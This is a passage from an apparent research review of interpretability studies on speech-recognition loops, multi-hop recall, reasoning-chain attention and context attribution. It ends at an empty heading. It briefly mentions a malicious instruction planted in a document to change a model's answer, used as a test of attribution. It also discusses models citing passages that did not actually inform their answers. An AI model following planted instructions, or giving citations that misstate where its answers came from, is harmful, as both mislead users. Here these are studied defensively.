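The top two rows both use UrbanSound8K, but their starting values differ by 24 points, probably because of the filter. The masking experiment used the heads' effects on the output to choose which ones to mask, the projection used differences between decoder states, and the retraining used lists of phrases. None of the three remedies relies on knowing which part of the audio or earlier text influenced a word.

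### Repetition loops

Loops also seem to depend on having a generative decoder. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) masked 30% of the audio in speech recordings and counted the extra words in the transcripts. Whisper-small inserted 51,797 words, 86% of them in loops. For wav2vec 2.0, which has no generative decoder, repetition made up less than 2% of insertions. A recogniser built on the language model Qwen3 inserted only 1,353 words, 3% of them repetitions, so a stronger language model does not necessarily produce more loops. Granite-Speech also uses a language model but compresses the audio heavily first, and repetition made up 49–57% of its insertions. The amount of detail that reaches the decoder may therefore matter more than how well the decoder predicts text.

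Experiments on Whisper's attention also suggest that the problem lies in how the decoder uses the audio. Glazer and colleagues collected 102 English and Japanese recordings that tended to cause loops. In each decoder layer, they replaced the output of cross-attention, self-attention or the feed-forward layer with one recorded on clean audio, or set it to zero. Changing cross-attention in layer 23 resolved 76% of the cases, and changing it in layer 18 resolved another 13%. Targeting only cross-attention head 13 in layer 18 reduced repetition by 78.1%. Unlike in the noise experiment, the head number refers to one head in one layer, so this result locates the problem much more precisely.

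Changing self-attention had no measurable effect. This is surprising, because Whisper uses the words it has already written to spell French plurals, and a loop looks like the model copying its own output. In text-only language models, *LoopGuard* (2026) shows that attention concentrates on the model's own recent output during loops. Glazer and colleagues propose that a loop begins when cross-attention stops tracking the current position in the audio, and that self-attention then keeps the loop going. In an example they traced, the output of layer 18's cross-attention was large at first and then declined, while self-attention's output stayed high throughout the loop.

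This fits the data, but the null result for self-attention is weaker than it looks because the experiment changed only one layer at a time. If several layers carry the repeated phrase, removing it from one may change nothing. The French study blanked the written cue in the decoder's input, which affected every layer at once. A fairer test would block self-attention to the repeated phrase across several neighbouring layers, as Geva and colleagues did for factual recall. It would also help to know whether the repaired transcripts were correct, since an intervention can stop a loop without restoring the spoken words.

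The repeated phrase often comes from the recording. When Glazer and colleagues skipped the top encoder layers, the model transcribed a sentence beginning "They worry me terribly" as "They worry me" over and over. The first copy is correct, and only the repeats have no basis in the audio.

When audio repeats, a recogniser can transcribe too many copies or too few. Glazer and colleagues mention a recording of ten "hey"s that Whisper turned into hundreds. In *Repetition, Not Length (2026)*, Whisper-large-v3 typically transcribed a quarter of the true number of repeats when it returned a transcript at all, while a recogniser without a generative decoder got the number right. Identical stretches of sound may make it hard for cross-attention to track how far the transcript has got, which could lead to either error.

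### Attention that jumps backwards

If a speech recogniser makes errors because it loses its place in the audio, its cross-attention might serve as a warning sign. *NPUsper* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses cross-attention this way to run Whisper on phones. Skipping the usual padding to 30 seconds saves computation, but Whisper then tends to add words after it has transcribed the whole clip.

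Lee and colleagues take the cross-attention weights in the last decoder layer, averaged over heads. For each content word $i$, they subtract the previous content word's weights $a_{p(i)}$ at every audio frame $f$ and smooth the result:

$$\delta_i(f) = a_i(f) - a_{p(i)}(f), \qquad f_i^{+} = \arg\max_f \delta_i(f), \qquad f_i^{-} = \arg\min_f \delta_i(f)$$

The frame $f_i^{+}$ is the one attention has moved to, and $f_i^{-}$ is the one it has moved from. Speech runs forwards, so a word is suspect if $f_i^{+} < f_i^{-}$. If one word draws mainly on frame 40 and the next on frame 48, attention has moved forwards and the second word is kept. If the last spoken word is at frame 90 and the next word Whisper outputs draws on frame 12, attention has moved backwards, so transcription stops and the new word is dropped.

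Whisper base, the smallest model tested, hallucinated on 34.4% of 250 LibriSpeech recordings without padding. The full method reduced this to zero, and 9.9% of its alarms were false. It has to skip punctuation and word fragments because their attention is too diffuse or erratic. Without that step and the smoothing, about three quarters of the alarms were false. With the same settings, the method reduced hallucination from 24.0% to 2.0% in Whisper small and from 36.4% to 6.8% in Whisper medium.

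*CAST (2026)*, a system for captioning television, detects loops from the text and tries to repair the transcript only after a phrase has appeared at least six times. Tracking which part of the audio each word drew on can expose the first extra copy, because the model jumps back to audio it has already transcribed. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same recordings, however, and the text rule works with any recogniser.

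The attention rule would miss many of the other errors. It compares each content word with the one before, so it doesn't work on a transcript that contains only "so". If attention stays on exactly the same frames throughout a loop, the difference is close to zero everywhere and the positions of its peaks mean little. Lee and colleagues tested speech but not noise, and attention may not move through noise in an orderly way.

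*Listen Like a Teacher* (Tripathi, Menon and colleagues, 2025) uses attention to train the model instead of to monitor it. One copy of Whisper processes clean speech while another learns from the same kind of speech with noise added, and the training penalises differences between their cross-attention maps. The paper reports fewer hallucinations on noisy speech, but the penalty is one of four training objectives, so the overall improvement does not show how much matching the attention maps contributed.

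### "White rice" for "white lice"

These errors are hardest to detect when the model replaces the spoken word with a likely one, because the recording contains speech, the transcript has no repetition, and attention may move forwards through the audio as it should. In the white-noise patching experiment described earlier, patches in either Whisper's encoder or its decoder could restore the spoken word. Similarly, patches in Qwen2-Audio's encoder corrected 171 of its 251 errors, and patches in its language model corrected 147.

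Glazer and colleagues take this as direct evidence that the bias originates in the encoder. The encoder does contain information about meaning. In its last layer, their probes could tell apart words from two categories, such as fruits and clothing, with an average accuracy of 85.6% over all pairs of categories. Some of that accuracy may come from sound, since countries were the easiest category and many of their names share endings such as "-ia". Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present.

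The patching results are hard to interpret. Glazer and colleagues tried patches throughout the encoder and decoder on sentences that the model had already got wrong. "Lice" and "rice" sound similar, so the model's choice between them may be close, and with so many patches, some would then produce the spoken word by chance. White noise in the encoder can also make the surrounding words less clear, which would weaken the decoder's prediction of "rice" even if that prediction formed entirely in the decoder.

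Two further experiments would clarify the origin. Applying the same patches to the 547 test sentences, out of 700, in which Whisper did not make this error would show how often the patches turn a right word into a wrong one. Patching only the frames of the surrounding words, then only the frames of "lice", would show whether the bias enters through the context or through the representation of the spoken word.

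## Two-step questions and long reasoning: facts that are not passed on in time

Whisper can encode the information needed to reject a recording of noise and still transcribe it as speech. Language models make a similar mistake with facts. A model may answer correctly when asked who performed "Imagine" or who married John Lennon, yet complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with the wrong name. To explain this error, it helps to know how a model retrieves a single fact and when that fact reaches the position that produces the answer.

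### Recalling one fact

In the knockout experiments described earlier, Geva and colleagues found that information about the relation in a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by" reaches the last position before information about the subject does. By then, early layers have added facts about the company at the subject's position, and attention can use the relation to extract the owner from there.

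Their other experiments show that early feed-forward layers contribute more than attention to the information GPT-2 builds up about a subject. They converted the model's representation of the subject into a ranking of vocabulary items and counted how many of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. Cancelling the output of ten neighbouring early feed-forward layers reduced it by about 88%, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%.

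To study extraction, they applied the same conversion to what attention adds to the last position. In 68.2% of prompts, the model's eventual answer was the top item in at least one layer's addition. Blocking attention to the subject reduced this to 30.2%. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own representation, so attention selects a fact that fits the relation instead of copying the most prominent one.

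GPT-2 and GPT-J are old models, and feed-forward and attention layers don't have the same roles in every model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early feed-forward layers in GPT-type models but finds that in models based on Qwen, facts are concentrated more in the attention layers.

### A second step that starts too late

A two-step question needs this process twice, and the second recall can't start until the first has produced a name. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied how six models from the LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Pythia families handle such questions. They built 82,020 questions from Wikidata and, for each model, removed those it could answer by a shortcut, such as when it completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono".

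They then compared cases where the model answered the whole question correctly with cases where it answered each step correctly, such as "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is", but failed when the two were combined.

To find where "John Lennon" appears, they copied a representation from the question into a second prompt that gets the model to describe whatever is inserted. If the model wrote about John Lennon, they counted the name as present. It appeared at the last token of "Imagine" in 41–78% of cases, mostly in early layers. The final answer appeared later, at the last position of the question, so information about John Lennon has to travel from "Imagine" to that position in between.

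The table gives the average layer at which each event first appeared, for correct and then for wrong answers. The last two columns are for a test described below.

| Model (layers) | Middle name appears at "Imagine" | Information reaches last position | Corrected by patching at "Imagine" | Corrected by patching at last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 / 9.1 | 12.8 / 8.1 | 41% | 42% |
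| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 / 7.4 | 15.5 / 17.0 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 / 11.9 | 10.2 / 7.5 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 / 29.2 | 29.1 / 20.1 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 / 4.9 | 11.9 / 8.1 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 / 6.3 | 11.2 / 9.3 | 63% | 62% |

LLaMA 3 8B best fits the paper's title. When it answers correctly, the name linking the two steps appears at layer 8.9 on average, and information moves on at about layer 10. When it fails, information moves on at about layer 7.5, before the name appears at layer 11.9.

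The other models fit less well. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the name appears slightly earlier in the failures. Information leaves earlier in the failures of five models, but the criteria differed for correct and wrong answers. For correct answers, one of the tests required that blocking attention make the answer wrong. For wrong answers, any change in the text was enough, which is easier to meet and could by itself make the transfer seem earlier.

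### Giving the model a second pass

Biran and colleagues tested the timing explanation by back-patching. They recorded a representation in a later layer, put it back at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the model continue. This gives the representation another pass through layers the model has already used, without adding new facts or a hint about the middle name. If those layers hold the fact needed for the second step, the model can now retrieve it.

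Depending on the model and position, back-patching corrected 32–66% of the wrong answers. A missing fact doesn't easily explain these errors, because the questions were chosen so that the model could supply both facts. In the error chains that Sadi and colleagues collected, by contrast, the models could almost never supply the first fact even when asked for it alone. Training a model on more facts about John Lennon might help with those errors, but it wouldn't obviously help here.

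However, the percentages are upper limits, because an answer counts as corrected if any combination of source and target layer works, and a 32-layer model has about 500 combinations. If each had a 0.1% chance of producing the right name by luck, and these chances were independent, about 39% of wrong answers would count as corrected. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real figure for luck should be lower, but the paper's main results include no control to measure it, such as inserting representations from unrelated questions and counting how often the right answer appears. The same rule explains why correct answers stayed at 100%, since only one combination had to leave them intact.

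### Do newer models still fail?

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on two-step questions that they had to answer without writing any reasoning. When asked for the last letter of the name of an Indian state's capital, DeepSeek V3 got 61% right and Kimi K2 69%, though some of their errors may come from spelling. On sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, they got only 21% and 27% right.

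Both models improved when the researchers put meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. Accuracy rose to 70% and 75% on the letter task, and to 24% and about 35% on the sums. With filler, the answer position draws less on the question and more on the dots, which have themselves drawn on the question. Brauer and colleagues confirmed that the dots carry content by transplanting the dots' stored keys and values from one question to another. On a simpler task, this moved the first question's answer from a typical rank of 96 to 11 among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

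When DeepSeek V3 got a sum wrong, both atomic numbers were still readable at the filler positions, but their total was not. The presence of both numbers suggests that the model had retrieved the facts but failed to combine them. The missing total is less informative, because a model about to write a wrong number is unlikely to have the right one ready.

The gain from filler also means that a shortage of layers can't be the only problem. A later dot can use an earlier dot's work only from a lower layer. Adding dots therefore can't make any chain of computation longer than the number of layers, so the gain must come from doing more work in parallel.

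Brauer and colleagues also cite a test in which Gemini 3 Pro answered 18% of three-step questions correctly without written reasoning and 34% with 300 counting tokens as filler. Large models of that generation still had trouble combining facts without writing out their reasoning. All three models have since had successors, and these results do not show whether the newest models share the weakness. The results are also not comparable with the rate in the 2024 study, because they do not separate out the questions where the model knew each fact individually.

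### What writing the steps changes

If a model first writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", the name becomes a token that enters at the bottom layer. Every later position can use it from there, so the second recall has all of the model's layers available. Biran and colleagues expect that prompting a model to reason in writing will work far better than back-patching.

Reasoning models write long chains of steps before they answer, and they depend heavily on results written in earlier steps. But they can still fail to use one of these results, particularly if it is thousands of tokens back. So we need to find out which earlier sentences an answer depends on.

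Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured this in a 14-billion-parameter model, R1-Distill-Qwen. They chose ten mathematics problems that it solved 25–75% of the time and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each, averaging 144 sentences. At every sentence $S_i$ they had the model continue 100 times from just after it, and 100 times from just before it, so that it could write some other sentence $T_i$ instead. Keeping only replacements with a clearly different meaning, they compared the two sets of final answers:

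$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $A$ is the answer with the sentence in place and $A'$ is the answer without it. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the two answers have the same distribution. For example, if a sentence raises the share of one answer from 40% to 90% and lowers the share of the only alternative from 60% to 10%, its importance is 0.75.

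Sentences that set a plan or reconsider an earlier step were more important than calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, had ranked calculations higher. For example, one problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first leans towards 20, because each of the five digits takes four bits. In sentence 13 it decides to convert the number to decimal, which leads to the correct answer, 19. An immediate answer at that point would still be wrong because the model hasn't calculated anything yet, but without this sentence it is much less likely to reach 19.

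Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the predictions for later sentences changed. In the same problem, blocking attention to sentence 12, where the model starts to recheck its answer of 20, affected the later sentences that point out the conflict and explain it. But across the 20 solutions, these effects correlated with the resampling results at only 0.20 on average, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The two methods measure somewhat different things, since resampling includes indirect effects, but correlations this low don't support relying on attention blocking alone to map a solution.

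### Tokens that carry the flow

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, work with tokens instead of sentences. They average attention weights into a graph where $W_{ik}$ is the attention that a later token $k$ gives to an earlier token $i$. Much of that attention goes to text that never affects the answer, so they first calculate how strongly each token connects to the answer, directly or through others, and then reweight the graph:

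$$h(\text{answer}) = 1, \qquad h(i) = \sum_{k>i} W_{ik}\,h(k), \qquad W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}$$

Suppose token $a$ puts a weight of 0.6 on the question and token $b$ puts 0.4 on it, but the answer puts only 0.1 on $a$ and 0.5 on $b$. The flow from the question to the answer is then 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 through $a$ and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 through $b$. About 77% of the flow therefore passes through $b$, even though $a$ draws more on the question.

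In Qwen3-4B's solutions to school mathematics problems, the tokens with the highest flow were mainly punctuation, line breaks, variable names and operators. The researchers masked attention to 20% of the tokens and had the model generate the rest again.

| Tokens masked | Answer changed | Correctness reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

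High-flow tokens matter more to the output, but this is partly because of how they were selected. They receive a lot of attention by definition, so masking them removes more attention and shifts more weight onto the remaining tokens. Masking other tokens that receive the same total attention would show whether flow towards the answer matters beyond that total. A full stop might hold a summary of the clause before it, or it might act like BERT's separator token, which receives large weights and contributes little.

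Dong and colleagues use the measure mainly for training. Giving high-flow tokens 1.5 times the usual weight in reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 39.4% to 43.4%, while favouring the lowest-flow 20% reduced it to 34.0%. The measure is therefore useful for deciding which tokens to train on. These results don't show that failed solutions have weaker flow, and the masking experiment did not compare failed and successful solutions.

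### Flow in failed solutions

That comparison comes from Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, a different group from the one that studied translation hallucinations. For each generated token $t$, they multiply the attention weight on an earlier token $k$ by the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}_t$, which is low when the model gives token $t$ a high probability:

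$$I_{t \leftarrow k} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left|\,\alpha^h_{tk}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t}{\partial \alpha^h_{tk}}\right|$$

They scale these values to sum to one for each token. Then, for each pair of steps, they average the values over all token pairs to map how much each step draws on the others.

In the lower layers, correct solutions keep drawing on the question and several earlier steps, while failed ones draw mostly on the current step and those next to it. In the upper layers, the final summary of a failed solution draws mainly on itself and the last few steps. The pattern appears in GPT-OSS-20B, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-32B.

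Step length could account for some of the difference. Because the score is an average over token pairs, a step half as long gets twice the score if it draws on itself just as much. Comparing solutions with matching step lengths would be more convincing.

### Cause or symptom?

A model may well stop attending to the question after it goes wrong, so weak flow could be a result of the error rather than its cause. Xu and colleagues address this with an intervention called StepFlow. In the bottom quarter of the layers, it sets a minimum for attention to the question while the model reasons, and for attention to the reasoning while the model writes the summary. In the top quarter, it adds a small part of each step's average value vector to the first token of the next step.

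With the intervention, R1-Distill-32B's accuracy rose from 54.9% to 66.7% on the 2025 AIME, a demanding school mathematics competition, but only from 72.6% to 74.5% on the 2024 exam. The intervention adds about 30–37% to the computing time. Using a similar amount of extra time for longer reasoning helped much less, with accuracy averaging 65.0% over both exams, compared with 70.6% for the intervention.

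In one of the repaired solutions, the model without StepFlow correctly derives the terms −468 sin θ and +36 sin θ, but leaves out the second when it adds them up and answers 593. With StepFlow, it combines them into −432 sin θ and gets the right answer, 540. The missing term was already in the text, just as a model can know both facts in a two-step question and still answer wrongly.

The gains make a causal role plausible, though Xu and colleagues call the link only suggestive. They argue that StepFlow does more than help generally, because it works best in the layers where they found the problem. But their layer comparison only widened the bands, from a quarter to a third to a half, so every version included those layers. Applying StepFlow to the middle layers alone would better test whether its effect depends on where it is applied.

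They also report that 72% of the corrected errors involved a forgotten premise or a result that was not carried forward, while 10–14% were conceptual. Without the same breakdown for the errors that remained, we can't tell whether StepFlow fixes errors of the first kind more readily or whether those errors are more common. The sample must also be small, since the two exams have only 60 problems and the models already solved many of them.

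A more direct experiment would change only the missing link. In the example above, researchers could raise attention to the sentence containing "+36 sin θ" just as the model adds the terms, and compare the effect with that of raising attention to another sentence by the same amount. In a correct solution, blocking attention to that sentence should make the model drop the term. Neither test requires new methods, since Bogdan and colleagues already block attention to individual sentences.

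Strong flow does not guarantee a correct answer, even if weak flow causes some failures. In one problem from the 2025 exam, the model wrongly dropped an absolute value in its third step, and the later steps followed this mistaken constraint more reliably with StepFlow than without it.

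## Answers from the document or from memory

A user may supply a document that contains the facts needed to answer a question, but the model may have learned the same facts, or different versions of them, in training. A correct answer can therefore come from the document or from the model's parameters, and a wrong answer can mean that the model ignored the document or used the wrong part of it. Comparing the answer with the document doesn't show which of these happened, so researchers have measured attention to the document, looked for attention heads that copy from it, and removed sentences from it to see whether the answer changes.

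### Attention as a warning sign

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, studied cases where the document contains the correct facts and the model still gets them wrong. For each attention head, they average the attention weights over the tokens of the supplied context and, separately, over the tokens generated so far. The lookback ratio compares the two averages:

$$\mathrm{LR}_t = \frac{\bar A_t(\text{context})}{\bar A_t(\text{context}) + \bar A_t(\text{new})}$$

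Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to a 300-token document and 40% to 20 generated tokens. The average attention per token is 0.002 for the document and 0.02 for the generated text, so the ratio of the document average to the sum of the two is only 0.09, even though most of the attention goes to the document. If the shares are the same after 40 generated tokens, the ratio rises to 0.17, so it partly depends on how long the answer already is.

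LLaMA-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 heads, so each generated token has 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues average each head's ratios over a span of text and train a linear classifier on the averages to predict whether the span is factual. They used the model's answers to 2,655 questions and its summaries of 1,000 news articles, with GPT-4o marking the hallucinated parts. The table compares this classifier with one trained on the model's representations at layer 28. It lists AUC in percent, first on the task used for training and then on the other task.

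| Unit of text | Training task | Lookback ratios | Representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked spans | Questions | 91.2 / 85.3 | 91.4 / 83.6 |
| Marked spans | Summaries | 88.8 / 82.0 | 83.3 / 84.7 |
| Eight-token windows | Questions | 87.1 / 66.1 | 97.3 / 57.7 |
| Eight-token windows | Summaries | 85.3 / 66.0 | 95.2 / 58.8 |

According to the paper, the ratios consistently transfer better between tasks, but this is true in three of the four rows. The windows are the more realistic test, because nobody has marked the hallucinated spans while a model is still writing. An AUC of 66 on the windows is better than chance but too low to rely on.

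The detector also works to some extent on a larger model. Chuang and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 13-billion-parameter model's 1,600 heads to the smaller model's 1,024. On new questions, the smaller model's detector then scored 80.6 on marked spans, while one trained directly on the larger model scored 93.3.

The detector also guided generation by picking one of eight candidates the model wrote for each chunk of eight tokens. This raised the share of correct summaries on a new dataset from 49.0% to 58.6%. When the representation-based classifiers picked instead, the share was 47.5–48.9%, so having more candidates doesn't explain the gain.

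Factual text went with a higher ratio of attention to the document in some heads and a lower ratio in others. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the heads with the lower ratio keep the answer consistent with itself. A single total, like the source contribution used for translation, would miss this difference between heads. The detector doesn't identify which passage the model used, and it gives the same warning whether the model ignored the document or misread it.

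### Heads that copy from the relevant passage

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that do the copying. They hid a sentence (the needle) in 1,000 to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence answers. One needle recommended having a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park when the weather is sunny. A head gets credit for a token if the model writes that token and the head's largest attention weight falls on the same token in the needle. With $k$ for the needle's tokens and $g_h$ for those the head copied, the score is:

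$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's scores over about 600 tests per model and counted it as a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1. In models from four families, only 3–6% of heads did. The scores of a base model and models fine-tuned from it correlate above 0.8, so fine-tuning barely changes which heads are retrieval heads. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), which tries to use these heads to improve long-context models, detects them by the same kind of copying.

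Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of all heads, lowered every model's score on the needle test to below 50 out of 100. Masking 50 random heads did much less damage. When only some of the retrieval heads were masked, the model's answer could include the sandwich but omit Dolores Park. When all of them were masked, the model recommended the Golden Gate Bridge.

Wu and colleagues then asked Mistral-7B-Instruct questions about news articles too recent for it to have learned. Masking retrieval heads lowered F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, by 9.2% and 23.1% in the two cases they report, while masking random heads had no significant effect. On general knowledge and reasoning tests that the model answered without writing out its reasoning, masking either kind of head made little difference. This is good evidence that the model uses retrieval heads much more when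 answering from the document than when answering from memory.

Retrieval heads also help distinguish the two kinds of wrong answer. In some failures without masking, the heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the text, which looks like misreading. In others, the model invented an answer while the heads attended mostly to the first token of the input, which often receives a head's attention when no other token is relevant. This looks more like ignoring the document. Researchers could test this interpretation by redirecting the heads' attention to the needle in a failed case and checking whether the model then answers correctly.

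The score counts only word-for-word copying, so a head that helps the model paraphrase a passage or combine two passages may score zero.

### Removing sentences

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, measure the effect of the document directly. They delete each sentence with a probability of one half, calculate how likely the model is to give its original answer with the remaining text, and repeat this at least 32 times. Then they fit a linear model:

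$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is kept and 0 if it is deleted, $p(v)$ is the probability of the original answer, and $w_i$ is the sentence's score. The fitting method pushes most scores to zero. Because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, this makes 32 deletions enough for a 98-sentence document in one example.

Deleting sentences in random groups, rather than one at a time, can give credit to sentences that repeat the same fact. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.9 if at least one of two such sentences is present and 0.1 if both are gone. Deleting either one alone changes nothing, so both would score zero, but the linear fit over all four combinations gives each a weight of about 2.2 (before the push towards zero).

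In tests on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite with 32 deletions matched or beat average attention, gradients, text similarity and single deletions. Average attention came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi. When a malicious instruction that Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted in the document changed the model's answer, ContextCite ranked that instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. However, the main comparison favours methods that delete text, because it also measures success by deleting text.

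The method needs dozens of runs for each answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* moves most of this computation to training, where it uses 2,000 examples with 32 deletions each to learn how much weight to give each attention head. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of one ordinary run of the model. Training on general instructions worked about as well as training on the task itself, and weights learned for single tokens also worked for sentences. However, each language model needs its own set of learned weights.

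The original version of ContextCite is less suited to long conversations. *Tokengeist* (2026) applied it with 64 deletions to conversations with a median of 77 sentences, and that is too few deletions to determine a score for every sentence. This matters less if only a few sentences affect the answer, as ContextCite assumes. But in a long conversation, a reply may depend on an earlier reply that itself depended on something else. *Tokengeist* traces these chains step by step, which improved ContextCite's results on every model tested.

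### When the document contradicts memory

The most direct way to tell whether an answer came from the document or from memory is to make the two disagree. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a value, such as a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages and asked the question again. If the edit changes a bridge's opening date from 1937 to 1960, a model that answers "1960" is following the document, while one that answers "1937" is using its memory.

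Models mostly followed the document, which fits the earlier finding that Pythia nearly always repeated a planted falsehood. Among cases with a clear result, the share of answers from memory rose from 1.2% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% in the 14-billion-parameter model. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 15.7%.

However, these rates don't measure how often the original answers came from memory. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2–5 years, Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date in 4.6% of cases, compared with 16.3% when they moved dates by 120–200 years. The source of the original answer can't depend on an edit made later, so the test partly measures how believable the false value is. A model that gives the edited date, "1960", might also have answered "1937" without any document.

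A third possible response is to point out the conflict. The 14-billion-parameter model did this in 140 cases, about a quarter of its records, giving both values and objecting to the source. Smaller Qwen models almost never did. An earlier version of the test changed the passages but not their titles, which roughly doubled the apparent rate of answers from memory because some models had evidently taken the original value from the titles.

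It is less clear which parts of a model favour the document and which favour memory. Abbas and colleagues cite studies that trace the competition to specific components. Retrieval heads are good candidates for favouring the document, and the early feed-forward layers that add facts about a subject are candidates for favouring memory. In small Qwen3 models, Jin and colleagues found that the strongest attention route from a fact in the prompt to the answer position usually makes a single jump. In their artificial tasks, the jump was mostly at layer 20 of 28, or layer 25 of 36 in the larger model. The document's version of the fact may reach the answer position at these layers, but they did not test this by intervention.

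Attention carries learned facts from the subject to the end of the prompt, as well as facts from the document, so memory does not depend on feed-forward layers alone. Some attention heads could even favour memory. Wu and colleagues tested the model with inserted facts ("needles") that it could not already know. Their masking experiment therefore shows that the model loses the document's fact, but not whether it would answer with a learned fact instead. Masking the same heads when the document contradicts a fact the model has learned would test this.

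### Supported by a document or caused by it

Many systems that answer from retrieved passages also cite them. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that already knows the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin", and then cites a document that agrees. The citation is correct because the document supports the answer, but it isn't faithful if the document didn't influence the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call attribution corroborative when it identifies sources that support an answer, and contributive when it identifies sources that influenced it.

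The difference matters most when the model has misread something. If a passage says that a drug failed in a trial and the model reports that it worked, a search for supporting sentences will find none. A contributive method could still identify the sentence that the model misread.

Checking whether the passages support an answer can't reveal whether the answer came from memory. Abbas and colleagues used a separate model to judge whether the passages implied each claim, and its judgments were no better than chance at identifying which claims came from memory and which from the passages. In the four larger models they tested, 89–100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for the other claims.

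Removing text doesn't fully solve the problem either. Across the six models, removing passages one at a time separated the two kinds of claim with an AUC of only 54–67. Comparing the model's predictions at the disputed token with and without the passages did better, averaging 79. But this comparison mainly shows whether the model could produce the fact from memory, and a model that could may still have taken it from the document.

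*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compares how each attribution method ranks a document's passages before and after the model is fine-tuned on the document's content. For Llama-3-8B, the before and after rankings from ContextCite and three similar methods agreed at only 0.36–0.43, where 1 means identical. Two random rankings of six passages, the number used in the paper's own benchmark, would agree at about 0.33.

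Trinh and colleagues call such scores unfaithful because a supporting passage's score can drop to near zero once the model has memorized the fact. I think whether the scores are unfaithful depends on what they are meant to measure. If the model would give the same answer without the passage, a low score correctly shows that removing the passage has no effect. It doesn't show that the passage is irrelevant or that the model didn't use it, because when the document and memory are each enough to produce the answer, removing only one of them can't show which the model used.

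Rewarding correct answers doesn't seem to make citations more faithful. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared three search agents trained by reinforcement learning to the models they started from, on four datasets. The rate of citations added after the fact did not change significantly in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and rose by 3.0 points in the other. The training did not reward agents for citing the passage that had produced the sentence.

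### Evidence in the middle of a long input

A model may also fail to use evidence because of its position in the prompt. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues placed the document containing the answer at different points in a long prompt. The models they tested generally did best when that document was near the beginning or end, and worse when it was in the middle.

One explanation for why tokens in the middle of the input can have less influence on the answer is that, in a decoder, early tokens have many routes to the answer position, while residual connections help preserve information from the most recent tokens. Jin and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that these two effects together can produce a U-shaped pattern of influence.

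But having many routes doesn't guarantee much influence. When Jin and colleagues replaced individual tokens, the effect on the answer was almost unrelated to the token's distance from it (correlations between −0.19 and 0.12). Their prompts were too short to rule out a position effect in long documents, but the result is a reason to check the theory against interventions. This is especially so because part of the theory relies on a version of rollout, which mostly measures position in decoders.

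If a model misses evidence in the middle of a document, its retrieval heads may be attending elsewhere. Researchers could test this by moving the same sentence through the document and measuring how much those heads attend to it at each position.

Irrelevant text in a long input can also make a model's answers worse, wherever the evidence is. Cohen-Wang and colleagues improved Llama-3-8B's answers by keeping only the sentences that ContextCite scored highest and asking the question again. Less distraction, the evidence's new position, or both could explain the improvement, since pruning removes irrelevant text and also moves the evidence.

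The 2023 result may not apply to current models, because developers have replaced the ones it describes several times since. Passing a needle test wouldn't show whether the result still holds, because copying one distinctive sentence is easier than combining facts from several places.

### Little reliance on the evidence, whether right or wrong

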